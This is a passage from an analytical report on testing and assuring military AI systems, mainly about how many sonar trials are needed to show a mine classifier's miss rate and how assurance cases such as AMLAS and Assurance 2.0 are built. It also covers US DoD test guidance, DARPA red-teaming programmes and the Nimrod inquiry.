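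This makes someone clearly responsible for testing the system against a manipulated sensor reading, which Kapusta and colleagues feared nobody would do. But it comes late, and a team that finds poisoned training data just before fielding may have to retrain the model and repeat much of the earlier testing.

### Which guidance is current

The stages in the table largely follow four test frameworks that the CDAO (2024) published in May of that year, covering the model, human use, system integration and operations. The office called them a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks. Later guidance seems to have developed from them, and the February guidebook devotes a section to them.

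The frameworks' current status is less clear. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still linked to all four in July 2026. On 13 November the DoD renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and moved its website. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue, but the announcement did not mention the test frameworks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new site had also dropped details of the office's structure and most of its leaders. The DoD does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the frameworks, but a programme manager would be safer relying on the manual and the guidebooks.

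In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the December 2024 version of the manual. That may soon change, since DOT&E said in March that it would re-examine and overhaul its test policies and manuals, partly to combine developmental and operational testing and speed up fielding. Combined tests could find faults earlier and save money, but operational testers could come to depend on trials that the programme designed to show progress.

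In June 2026, the February guidebook was still on the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. The only new test manual from 2026 on the Department of War's list, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), covers cyber testing during development.

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and error. The February guidebook leaves a full treatment of both to later editions, and the September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. A language model that drafts plans for a headquarters therefore falls largely outside all three documents, although armed forces test such models in other ways.

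CNAS warned about hidden AI in March 2025, but the manual has no procedure for finding a learned component that a subcontractor has not mentioned. This is a basic gap because the manual's duties start only once programme staff know that their system contains AI. A simple remedy would be to require every supplier to declare such components before test planning begins.

### What the published results cover

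DOT&E's annual report is the best recent source on how US systems perform in independent evaluations, but its totals cover all kinds of equipment and do not separate out AI. The figures below are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

| Judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 systems (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
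| Survivable | 6 of 12 systems (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The fall in effectiveness may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 53 per cent, a batch of 11 systems would include four or fewer effective ones about one time in five. The drop in suitability is harder to explain by chance. DOT&E attributed the poor results to unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and shortfalls in training, most of which laboratory tests of a model would not detect.

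DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. One reason the others fell short was that some of the systems tested did not represent those the forces would field. Learned components could make this problem more common, since a developer can quickly replace a model without changing anything an inspector would see. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E had too little data from early fielding or early tests to make a full assessment.

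DOT&E's main annual report has no separate entry for, or evaluation of, the Maven Smart System, which Vincent describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled platform for command and intelligence. The drive to make Maven a formal programme accelerated only in 2026, so a later report may include it.

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, ending with DASH-3, to find out whether AI and the tools industry could offer were ready, and how good the AI was. Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, quotes a team member saying that the results bore out all of the team's hypotheses, with varying degrees of improvement. The time saving in the headline comes from an experiment with tools still in development, described by people who helped run it, and not from an independent test of a fielded system. A commander deciding whether to use such a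 tool would also need to know how many of its ten-second recommendations were sound, and how many of the bad ones the officers caught.

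## How many tests are enough

A classifier that finds all 100 mines in a trial has not proved that it meets the navy's requirement to miss no more than 1 in 100, because a classifier that misses 2 in 100 on average has about a 13 per cent chance of the same result. Before the navy can choose the size of the trial, it has to decide how much risk of approving a bad classifier it will accept.

### The zero-failure rule

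Suppose the classifier misses each mine with probability *p*, and the result for one mine has no bearing on the next. The chance that it finds all *n* mines in a trial is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the navy wants to be 95 per cent confident, it needs enough mines that a classifier at the limit would get through by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time. For any confidence level *C*, that means:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

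Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest trial:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.01 and *C* at 0.95, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the navy needs 299 mines with no misses. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*p*, so showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 mines with no misses.

The navy could also allow one or two misses and use more mines. It would then add up the chances of each allowed number of misses, including zero, and increase *n* until a classifier at the limit has no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The table gives the results for a limit of 1 in 100.

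| Misses allowed | Mines needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A classifier with half the miss rate the navy allows would still fail the smallest trial 78 per cent of the time, so a supplier who is confident in its product should want a larger one. The navy should set both the number of mines and the number of permitted misses in advance. If a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent takes the 299-mine trial ten times, with fresh mines each time, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once.

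These figures also cover only one claim. The careful specification sets separate limits for sand and gravel, so testing both takes 598 mines. If the navy wanted the same assurance in each of 24 combinations of seabed, depth and wave height, it would need 7,176.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

A navy may have good reason to want a miss rate far below 1 in 100. If the chance of missing each mine is *p*, the chance of missing at least one of *m* mines is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For 100 mines, this is 63 per cent at a miss rate of 1 in 100 and about 1 per cent at 1 in 10,000. But demonstrating the lower rate would take about 30,000 independent recordings of real mines, which no navy is likely to have.

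In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

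Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take 16 days. A computer can replay sonar recordings much faster than a vessel can make them, but the number of different mines available to the navy would limit testing of the classifier long before computer time did, and replaying the same recordings would not add new mines. They also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the software.

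Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a perfect test. An observer who starts with no view about a program, and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will last a further million.

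Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For the sonar classifier, retraining after a miss produces a new model, so strictly speaking the count towards 299 starts again.

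### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how the developer built it or how similar systems have performed, and Bayes' theorem lets her combine that knowledge with the test results. But for very low failure rates, nearly all her confidence has to come from what she believed before the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million, must have put that chance at about 46 per cent beforehand.

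At more modest levels, prior evidence can save a lot of testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. The figure drops to 69 million if an assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if she is only 10 per cent sure.

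Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor only for beliefs that she can justify and fills in the rest pessimistically. Suppose the navy has confidence *θ* that the classifier's miss rate is no higher than a goal *ε*. The method places all the remaining belief just above the limit *p*, where a bad classifier is hardest to detect. After *n* mines with no misses, the navy's confidence that the classifier meets the limit is at least:

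*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With a goal of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 1 in 100, a navy that starts out 90 per cent sure needs 83 mines to reach 95 per cent, while one that starts out 10 per cent sure needs 569. "Confidence" here means the probability that the classifier is good enough, whereas the 95 per cent in the zero-failure rule is only how often a classifier at the limit would fail the trial.

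The 90 per cent is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations, or from a simple safety system that engineers have verified by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a stop. No such backup exists for a mine that the classifier misses. A supplier's record offers only limited support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore support a figure of only about 92 per cent.

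A more recent American paper, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), proposes that testers use checklists to score a programme's development choices, such as whether the team defined the limits of its hardware, and plan testing around the scores. This is a sensible way to decide where to look for problems. But the paper doesn't offer a way to convert a score into a number of tests, and without evidence that high-scoring programmes fail less often, a navy shouldn't use the score to justify a smaller trial.

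Another option is to design the whole system so that no one component has to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidance took this approach in the early 1990s by barring assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The navy could likewise run a second classifier from a different supplier. If each missed 1 mine in 100 independently, the pair would miss 1 in 10,000. But a mine that one classifier misses is probably a difficult one, and if the other classifier misses 30 per cent of those, the pair will miss 3 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates where it matters most.

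*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting a new system's use at first and extending it as safe operation accumulates. The navy could also gather evidence this way without exposing many ships at once, but it would need a way to detect the system's misses that doesn't depend on losing a ship.

### When tests are not independent

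Every figure so far depends on the mines being independent, which is rarely true in sonar trials. A survey team usually records many images at each site. If the classifier misses one mine because the local mud absorbs sound, it will probably miss others there too.

Suppose the navy has 300 clips of mines from 30 sites, ten from each, and that results at the same site have a correlation of 0.3. Correlation inflates the variance of the average result by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

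1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of clips per site and *ρ* is the correlation, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 300 clips therefore provide about as much information as 300/3.7, or 81, independent ones. With zero misses in 81 clips, the zero-failure rule supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 3.6 per cent, well short of the navy's requirement.

More clips from the same sites would hardly help. With 100 clips per site, the navy would have 3,000 clips, equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and no number of extra clips from these sites could raise the equivalent number above 100. Visiting more sites would help much more. With ten clips from each, 111 sites would be enough.

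The design effect is only an approximation when misses are very rare, and the correlation is hard to estimate. If the classifier misses no mines, the results contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the navy would have to use a figure from an earlier version that did miss some. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends analysing AI test results with explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each test item is. The paper applies these models to tests of language models, but sonar testers could treat sites in much the same way.

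Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between tests can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they consider an assessor who is 75 per cent sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, but has some doubt about whether the tests are independent. As the system passes more tests without a failure, the least confidence she can justify in a looser limit of one failure in 10,000 demands first rises and then falls.

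The fall makes sense because a very long perfect run might mean that the tests are all easy or that the people scoring them are overlooking failures. If the sonar classifier finds 5,000 mines in a row, the navy should start to doubt the recordings. It could check them by adding recordings of mines that an earlier version missed and leaving these out of the count. In Salako and Zhao's example of driverless cars, a few failures among many successes eventually allow more confidence than no failures would, because they make it less likely that the successes were an artefact of the testing.

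### When conditions shift

Suppose the classifier misses 0.5 per cent of mines in calm water and 5 per cent in rough water. Its overall miss rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

- With 90 per cent calm water and 10 per cent rough, it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.95 per cent.
- With half of each, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5, or 2.75 per cent.

The same classifier meets the requirement in one mixture of conditions, but in the other it misses nearly three times as many mines as allowed. It exceeds the limit once rough water makes up more than about 11 per cent of the work. A summer trial could easily give the wrong result for a winter operation.

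If the navy knows the miss rate in each condition, it can recalculate the average for any mixture. But an ordinary trial usually doesn't measure each rate very precisely. In a 299-mine trial with a 90/10 mixture, only about 30 mines would lie in rough water, and finding all 30 would support only the claim that the miss rate there is no more than 9.5 per cent. The navy should therefore do a larger share of its testing in rough water than it does of its work, then reweight the results.

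Reweighting can't correct for a condition that the trial left out. If a storm covers the seabed with silt and none of the test recordings contain silt, the navy has no miss rate for silty seabed to put into the sum. The operating domain limits this danger only to the extent that someone can tell when the vessel has left it.

Records from service could supply some of the missing figures if they contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a classifier made an error but not which kind. They found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the sonar classifier, a log might show 4 errors among 50,000 objects. If 100 of those objects were mines, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero,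 if all four errors were false alarms, to 4 per cent, if all four were missed mines. Navies also have difficulty knowing when the classifier has missed a mine, because nobody normally goes back to inspect an object that it ignored.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing looks for failures that appear only when certain conditions occur together. If the navy lists five conditions (seabed, depth, wave height, speed and type of mine) with four values each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations.

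Sixteen well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of values. Five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, so sixteen tests can cover all 160 only if no combination repeats. Mathematicians know how to construct such a set.

Using only 16 tests is a large saving, but they include just 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three conditions and their values. If the classifier fails only when deep water, gravel and a heavy swell occur together, the tests have a 1 in 4 chance of including that combination. Covering all 640 combinations takes at least 64 tests.

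Pair coverage also gives very little information about how often the classifier fails. If each test uses a single mine, a classifier that misses half the mines in deep water over gravel has an even chance of passing the only test that includes both conditions. The 16 mines aren't a random sample, because the design gives a rare heavy swell as much weight as a calm sea. Even if they were, finding them all would support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 17 per cent. The navy would need 4,784 mines to use 299 in each of the 16 tests. The list of conditions may also leave out one that matters, such as weed on the mine.

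Testers can use a coverage set to find faults early with little effort, but a random sample from realistic conditions is a better basis for estimating a miss rate.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

Random sampling measures how the classifier performs on average, but an enemy can exploit the specific cases it misses. Suppose the classifier always misses a mine lying at one particular angle beside a boulder, and 1 mine in 1,000 lies that way. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, and a trial with 299 randomly placed mines has a 74 per cent chance of including no such mine. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can lay every mine that way and raise the miss rate to 100 per cent.

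Red-teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker, searches for such weaknesses directly. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while hundreds of random tests may miss it. An unsuccessful attempt proves much less, because another team with more time or a captured vessel might succeed. The red team's report therefore needs to state how much effort the team made and what it knew about the system.

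Once the red team has settled on a particular attack, ordinary statistics apply again. If the navy tests a coating on 59 independent mines and the classifier finds them all, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that the coating defeats the classifier less than 5 per cent of the time. That figure applies only to the coating tested, and an enemy could use a different one.

There is little public evidence about attacks on real military systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to build a model red team for battlefield AI, concludes that the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's targets are autonomous ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within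 one to three years.

SABER's design addresses some of the weaknesses of ordinary red-teaming. The organisers will give the team different amounts of information about the system to see how much access matters, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team must also consider effects on several sensors, because fooling a vehicle's camera may achieve little if its laser scanner still works. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told SIGNAL Media that defenders have concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, followed by the same exercises with drones.

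DARPA does not appear to have published results from these exercises, and the work is still under way. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract that includes field tests.

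### What simulation can add

A computer could generate 30,000 simulated mines over a weekend, so simulation seems to make the required number of tests practical. Engineers can also use importance sampling to focus on rare dangers. They simulate heavy swells far more often than the vessel will meet them, then reduce their weight in the final estimate. Salako and Muhammad caution that such methods typically need a validated simulator, detailed records or fully specified prior beliefs.

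A rough calculation shows how much depends on the validation. Suppose the classifier misses a share *s* of simulated mines, and that the simulator misrepresents a share *u* of real ones in some way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini suggest assuming the worst whenever a modelling assumption breaks down, which gives a cautious limit on the real miss rate:

(1 − *u*)*s* + *u*

If *s* is 1 in 10,000 and *u* is 1 in 200, the limit is about 0.51 per cent, and almost all of it comes from doubts about the simulator. To show that *u* is below 1 in 200, the navy would have to compare simulated and real results for 598 mines and find no disagreement that matters. But if the classifier found all 598 mines in the real tests, those results would support a miss rate below 0.5 per cent without any simulation.

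Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving their absence. Engineers can run all 1,024 combinations, see where the classifier performs poorly and use the scarce real mines there. They can also try attacks that would be dangerous or expensive at sea. Good simulated results may justify some of the prior confidence that allows a smaller live trial, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, if earlier simulations have closely matched results with real mines.

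### The search for mathematical guarantees

Some researchers hope to predict performance from theory, so that assurance depends less on the number of tests. DARPA is funding this work through Artificial Intelligence Quantified, a programme on generative AI. DARPA's *AIQ* argues that current evaluations resemble quizzes for people, and that there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording of the questions. DARPA wants mathematics that can guarantee when a capability will or won't appear.

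Some of the programme's teams derive theoretical limits on what a model will do, and Kitware tests their predictions on large models and datasets under a $3.7 million contract (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). This is a good arrangement because wrong predictions should be exposed publicly. Patrick Shafto reviewed the programme's first year in a keynote talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. In the abstract, he writes that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

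The programme helped fund *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), which concerns predicting test scores from stored answers. That could make evaluation cheaper, but a predicted benchmark score is much weaker than a guarantee about a system in the field, and DARPA does not appear to have published such a guarantee for any fielded military system. Another of its programmes, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Explicit reasoning steps may be easier to verify than a trained network, though a sonar system would still have to learn to recognise mines from recordings.

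## Assurance cases for a learned component

Suppose the navy runs its trial and the classifier finds all 299 mines on sand and all 299 on gravel. That result justifies fielding the vessel only if the test sites resembled the waters the navy has to clear and the vessel carries the same classifier that was tested. An assurance case sets out this kind of reasoning in writing so that someone who had no part in the work can check it. Other approaches to assurance mostly specify the evidence a developer must produce. The explicit argument is the main novelty of assurance cases, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report.

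### How an assurance case fits together

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of an assurance case they are building for a computer model of UK airspace. The top-level claim is about the whole system, and context defines its terms and limits. A strategy divides the argument into strands, each containing narrower claims that are ultimately supported by evidence, such as a test report. The team also records its assumptions and its reasons for particular choices, such as why it measured one thing and not another. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that their model is assured, and for now they use the case to identify the evidence they still have to produce.

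Engineers often draw the case as a tree. They mostly use two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which grew out of work at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard in the 1990s. The notations differ mainly in vocabulary. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice of making safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s.

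A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim well enough, for instance because the testers used an older version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

### York's method for machine learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to build an assurance case for a learned component. The team works through six stages as it develops the component, often returning to earlier ones. For each stage, AMLAS provides an argument pattern, which is a template with blanks for the system's details. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the whole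 process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

| Stage | What the team does | What it produces, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component | A description of the component and its safety requirements |
| Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Machine-learning requirements and a check that they match the originals |
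| Data | Decides what the data must contain, then collects and checks them | Separate development, test and verification data, with a log of how the team made them |
| Model learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| Verification | Tests the model on data that its developers have not used | Verification results and a justification of the data |
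| Deployment | Installs the model in the real system and tests it there | A log of assumptions, integration test results and a report on the hardware and software |

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the stages for a driverless car that must stop at stop signs. They start with how many signs the car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful human driver. After considering the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, they require the detector to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames.

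The same reasoning could change the navy's target. If the navy wants the operator and the classifier together to miss no more than 1 mine in 100, and the operator wrongly dismisses 1 flagged mine in 200, the classifier can miss only about 1 in 200.

In the requirements stage, Paterson and colleagues set a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a common score that combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and how accurately the detector locates each sign. A single score is convenient for developers, but a detector can score well overall while doing poorly on one of these measures. The team therefore has to show that a detector above the threshold also meets each of the original requirements.

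AMLAS requires the same four properties of data as JSP 936, so a British defence team will find the data stage familiar. In the car example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to remove road signs not used there. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. During model learning, they record every important design choice and pick the model with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

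For verification, people independent of the developers look for realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also increase simulated fog until the detector's performance falls below its target, then compare that fog level with what the car is likely to meet. These hard cases would not replace the random sample the navy needs to estimate a miss rate.

Paterson and colleagues report that developers who applied AMLAS to an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer discovered a new hazard only after deployment began. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to revisit their original hazard analysis.

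AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits the sonar classifier better than a system that learns by trial and error. AMLAS starts from the wider system's safety requirements, and its scoping argument rests on the stated assumption that the system's engineers have identified the right ones. If they have overlooked a hazard, the team could complete all six stages and still leave that hazard uncontrolled.

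### A short case for the sonar classifier

The navy's top claim might read: "On the vessel, within its operating domain, the classifier misses no more than 1 mine in 100 on sand, and no more than 1 in 100 on gravel." The context would include a definition of a miss and the operating domain, which covers depths of 10 to 50 metres and a list of mine types. The central argument rests on five claims.

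| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The classifier found all 299 mines on sand and all 299 on gravel in the only trial it took | The trial report, and the plan the navy approved beforehand |
| The testers knew where every mine lay | Divers' records of the inert mines they placed |
| The mines and sites were a fair, independent sample of the operating domain | Seabed charts, records of the waves and the list of mine types |
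| The developers had never used the trial recordings | The test team's records of who held the data |
| The vessel carries the classifier that took the trial | Software version records |

The argument also needs the side condition that no other flaw in the trial could have let a bad classifier pass. A separate team could look for such flaws and report what it found. A full case would add AMLAS's arguments about training and data, and cover false alarms and behaviour outside the domain.

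Suppose a reviewer discovers that the supplier compressed the classifier after the trial to fit it on the vessel's computer. This undercuts the case, because the trial results belong to a slightly different program. The test team can settle the matter with little effort by replaying all 598 recordings on the vessel's computer, as long as nobody used them to tune the compression. If the compressed classifier misses even one mine, it fails the rule the navy set in advance.

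Next, a sailor remembers an exercise in which the same classifier missed 4 of 40 mines on gravel below 40 metres. If its true miss rate there were 1 in 100, four or more misses would happen less than once in 1,000 such exercises. The misses are evidence against the claim itself, and further success in shallower water would not outweigh that evidence. The navy could retrain the classifier and start a new trial. If it needs the vessel sooner, it will have to limit the claim on gravel to depths of 10 to 40 metres.

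Narrowing the claim also reduces the evidence for it. If 60 of the 299 mines on gravel lay below 40 metres, only 239 remain inside the new limits, and finding all 239 supports a claim that the miss rate is no more than about 1.25 per cent. The navy would have to test 60 more mines in shallower water to claim the original miss rate, even within the narrower limits.

The hardest doubt concerns an enemy who learns which mines the classifier misses. More evidence cannot remove this doubt, since neither a clean trial nor an unsuccessful red team rules out a hidden weakness. The navy therefore has to add a condition to the claim:

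"The classifier, running on the vessel and within its operating domain, misses no more than 1 mine in 100 on each type of seabed, provided that whoever laid the mines did not know the classifier's weaknesses. On gravel, this claim applies only down to 40 metres."

A commander can use this version. If an enemy captures one of the vessels, she knows that the condition may no longer hold and that she should stop relying on the figure.

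### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and critics worry that this will lead them to look only for evidence in its favour, a form of confirmation bias. The loss of an RAF aircraft shows how serious the consequences can be.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel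 Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

According to the findings that Parallel Project Training reprints, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and came to treat the safety case as paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, later said that, as a result, 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were still open or poorly controlled when the contractor handed over the supposedly complete case. He also said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in writing it, and very few knew that it existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them argued that equipment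 was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

It is easy to make the same assumption about a classifier that has just found 598 mines in a row. But bias explains only part of the Nimrod failure. Anyone who had read that 40 per cent of the risks remained open could have objected, whatever they believed about the aircraft. The safety case was also long, expensive and remote from the people who flew and repaired the Nimrod.

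In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and writing them inside the services, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He warned that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) charts, some of them yards long, can be so complex that they give false comfort. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. In December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

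### Stricter arguments and deliberate doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural danger. External reviewers offer some protection, but they usually appear only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, their revised approach to assurance cases, to make authors confront doubts at every step.

Part of the remedy is stricter reasoning. In many assurance cases, the lower claims make the claim above them likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the higher claim to follow necessarily wherever possible. "Every hazard on our list is under control, so the aircraft is safe" does not meet this standard, because the list may be incomplete. The case would also need the side condition "the list contains every serious hazard", supported by its own evidence. During development, a placeholder claim that something is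 missing can keep a gap visible until somebody fills it.

Authors must also ask whether their evidence would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. If *e* is the evidence, *c* the claim and ¬*c* the counterclaim that *c* is false, the strength of the evidence is:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)]

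Strong evidence scores close to 1 and useless evidence scores 0. Suppose the claim is that the classifier misses 1 mine in 1,000, and the counterclaim is that it misses 1 in 50. If detections are independent, a good classifier has a 74 per cent chance of finding all 299 mines and a bad one has about a 0.2 per cent chance, so finding them all scores about 0.99. If the recordings come from the same survey as the training data, a classifier that has only learned to recognise sand might also find them all, say 70 per cent of the time. The same test result would then score only 0.03, making it almost worthless as evidence for the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "high" and "low" to invented probabilities.

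A similar point applies to the claim that a system "passed *N* tests". Almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts the failures. The claim should instead be that the system passed *N* tests in a row and failed no others, which is why the sonar case specifies "the only trial it took".

A separate team could also write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Its job is easier than that of the team that wrote the original case, because it needs only one strong defeater. For the Nimrod, a countercase team might have started by asking where fuel could meet a hot surface.

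Judging how confident a decision-maker should be in the finished case is harder. If every step is strict and the supporting claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each claim. The sonar case has five supporting claims and a side condition. At 95 per cent confidence in each of the six, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. A more cautious method adds the six 5 per cent doubts together, which leaves 70 per cent confidence. To reach 95 per cent overall by multiplication, the navy would need more than 99 per cent confidence in each. These figures are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 other methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results.

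Stricter arguments can also be too hard to follow for the people best placed to challenge them. Graydon (2015), a NASA researcher, doubted that writing assurance arguments in formal logic would improve them enough to be worth the effort, partly because fewer people could read them. Bloomfield and Rushby use ordinary language, so the objection applies less to their approach. It still matters for the navy, because the sailor who remembered the failed exercise couldn't review the case if she couldn't follow it.

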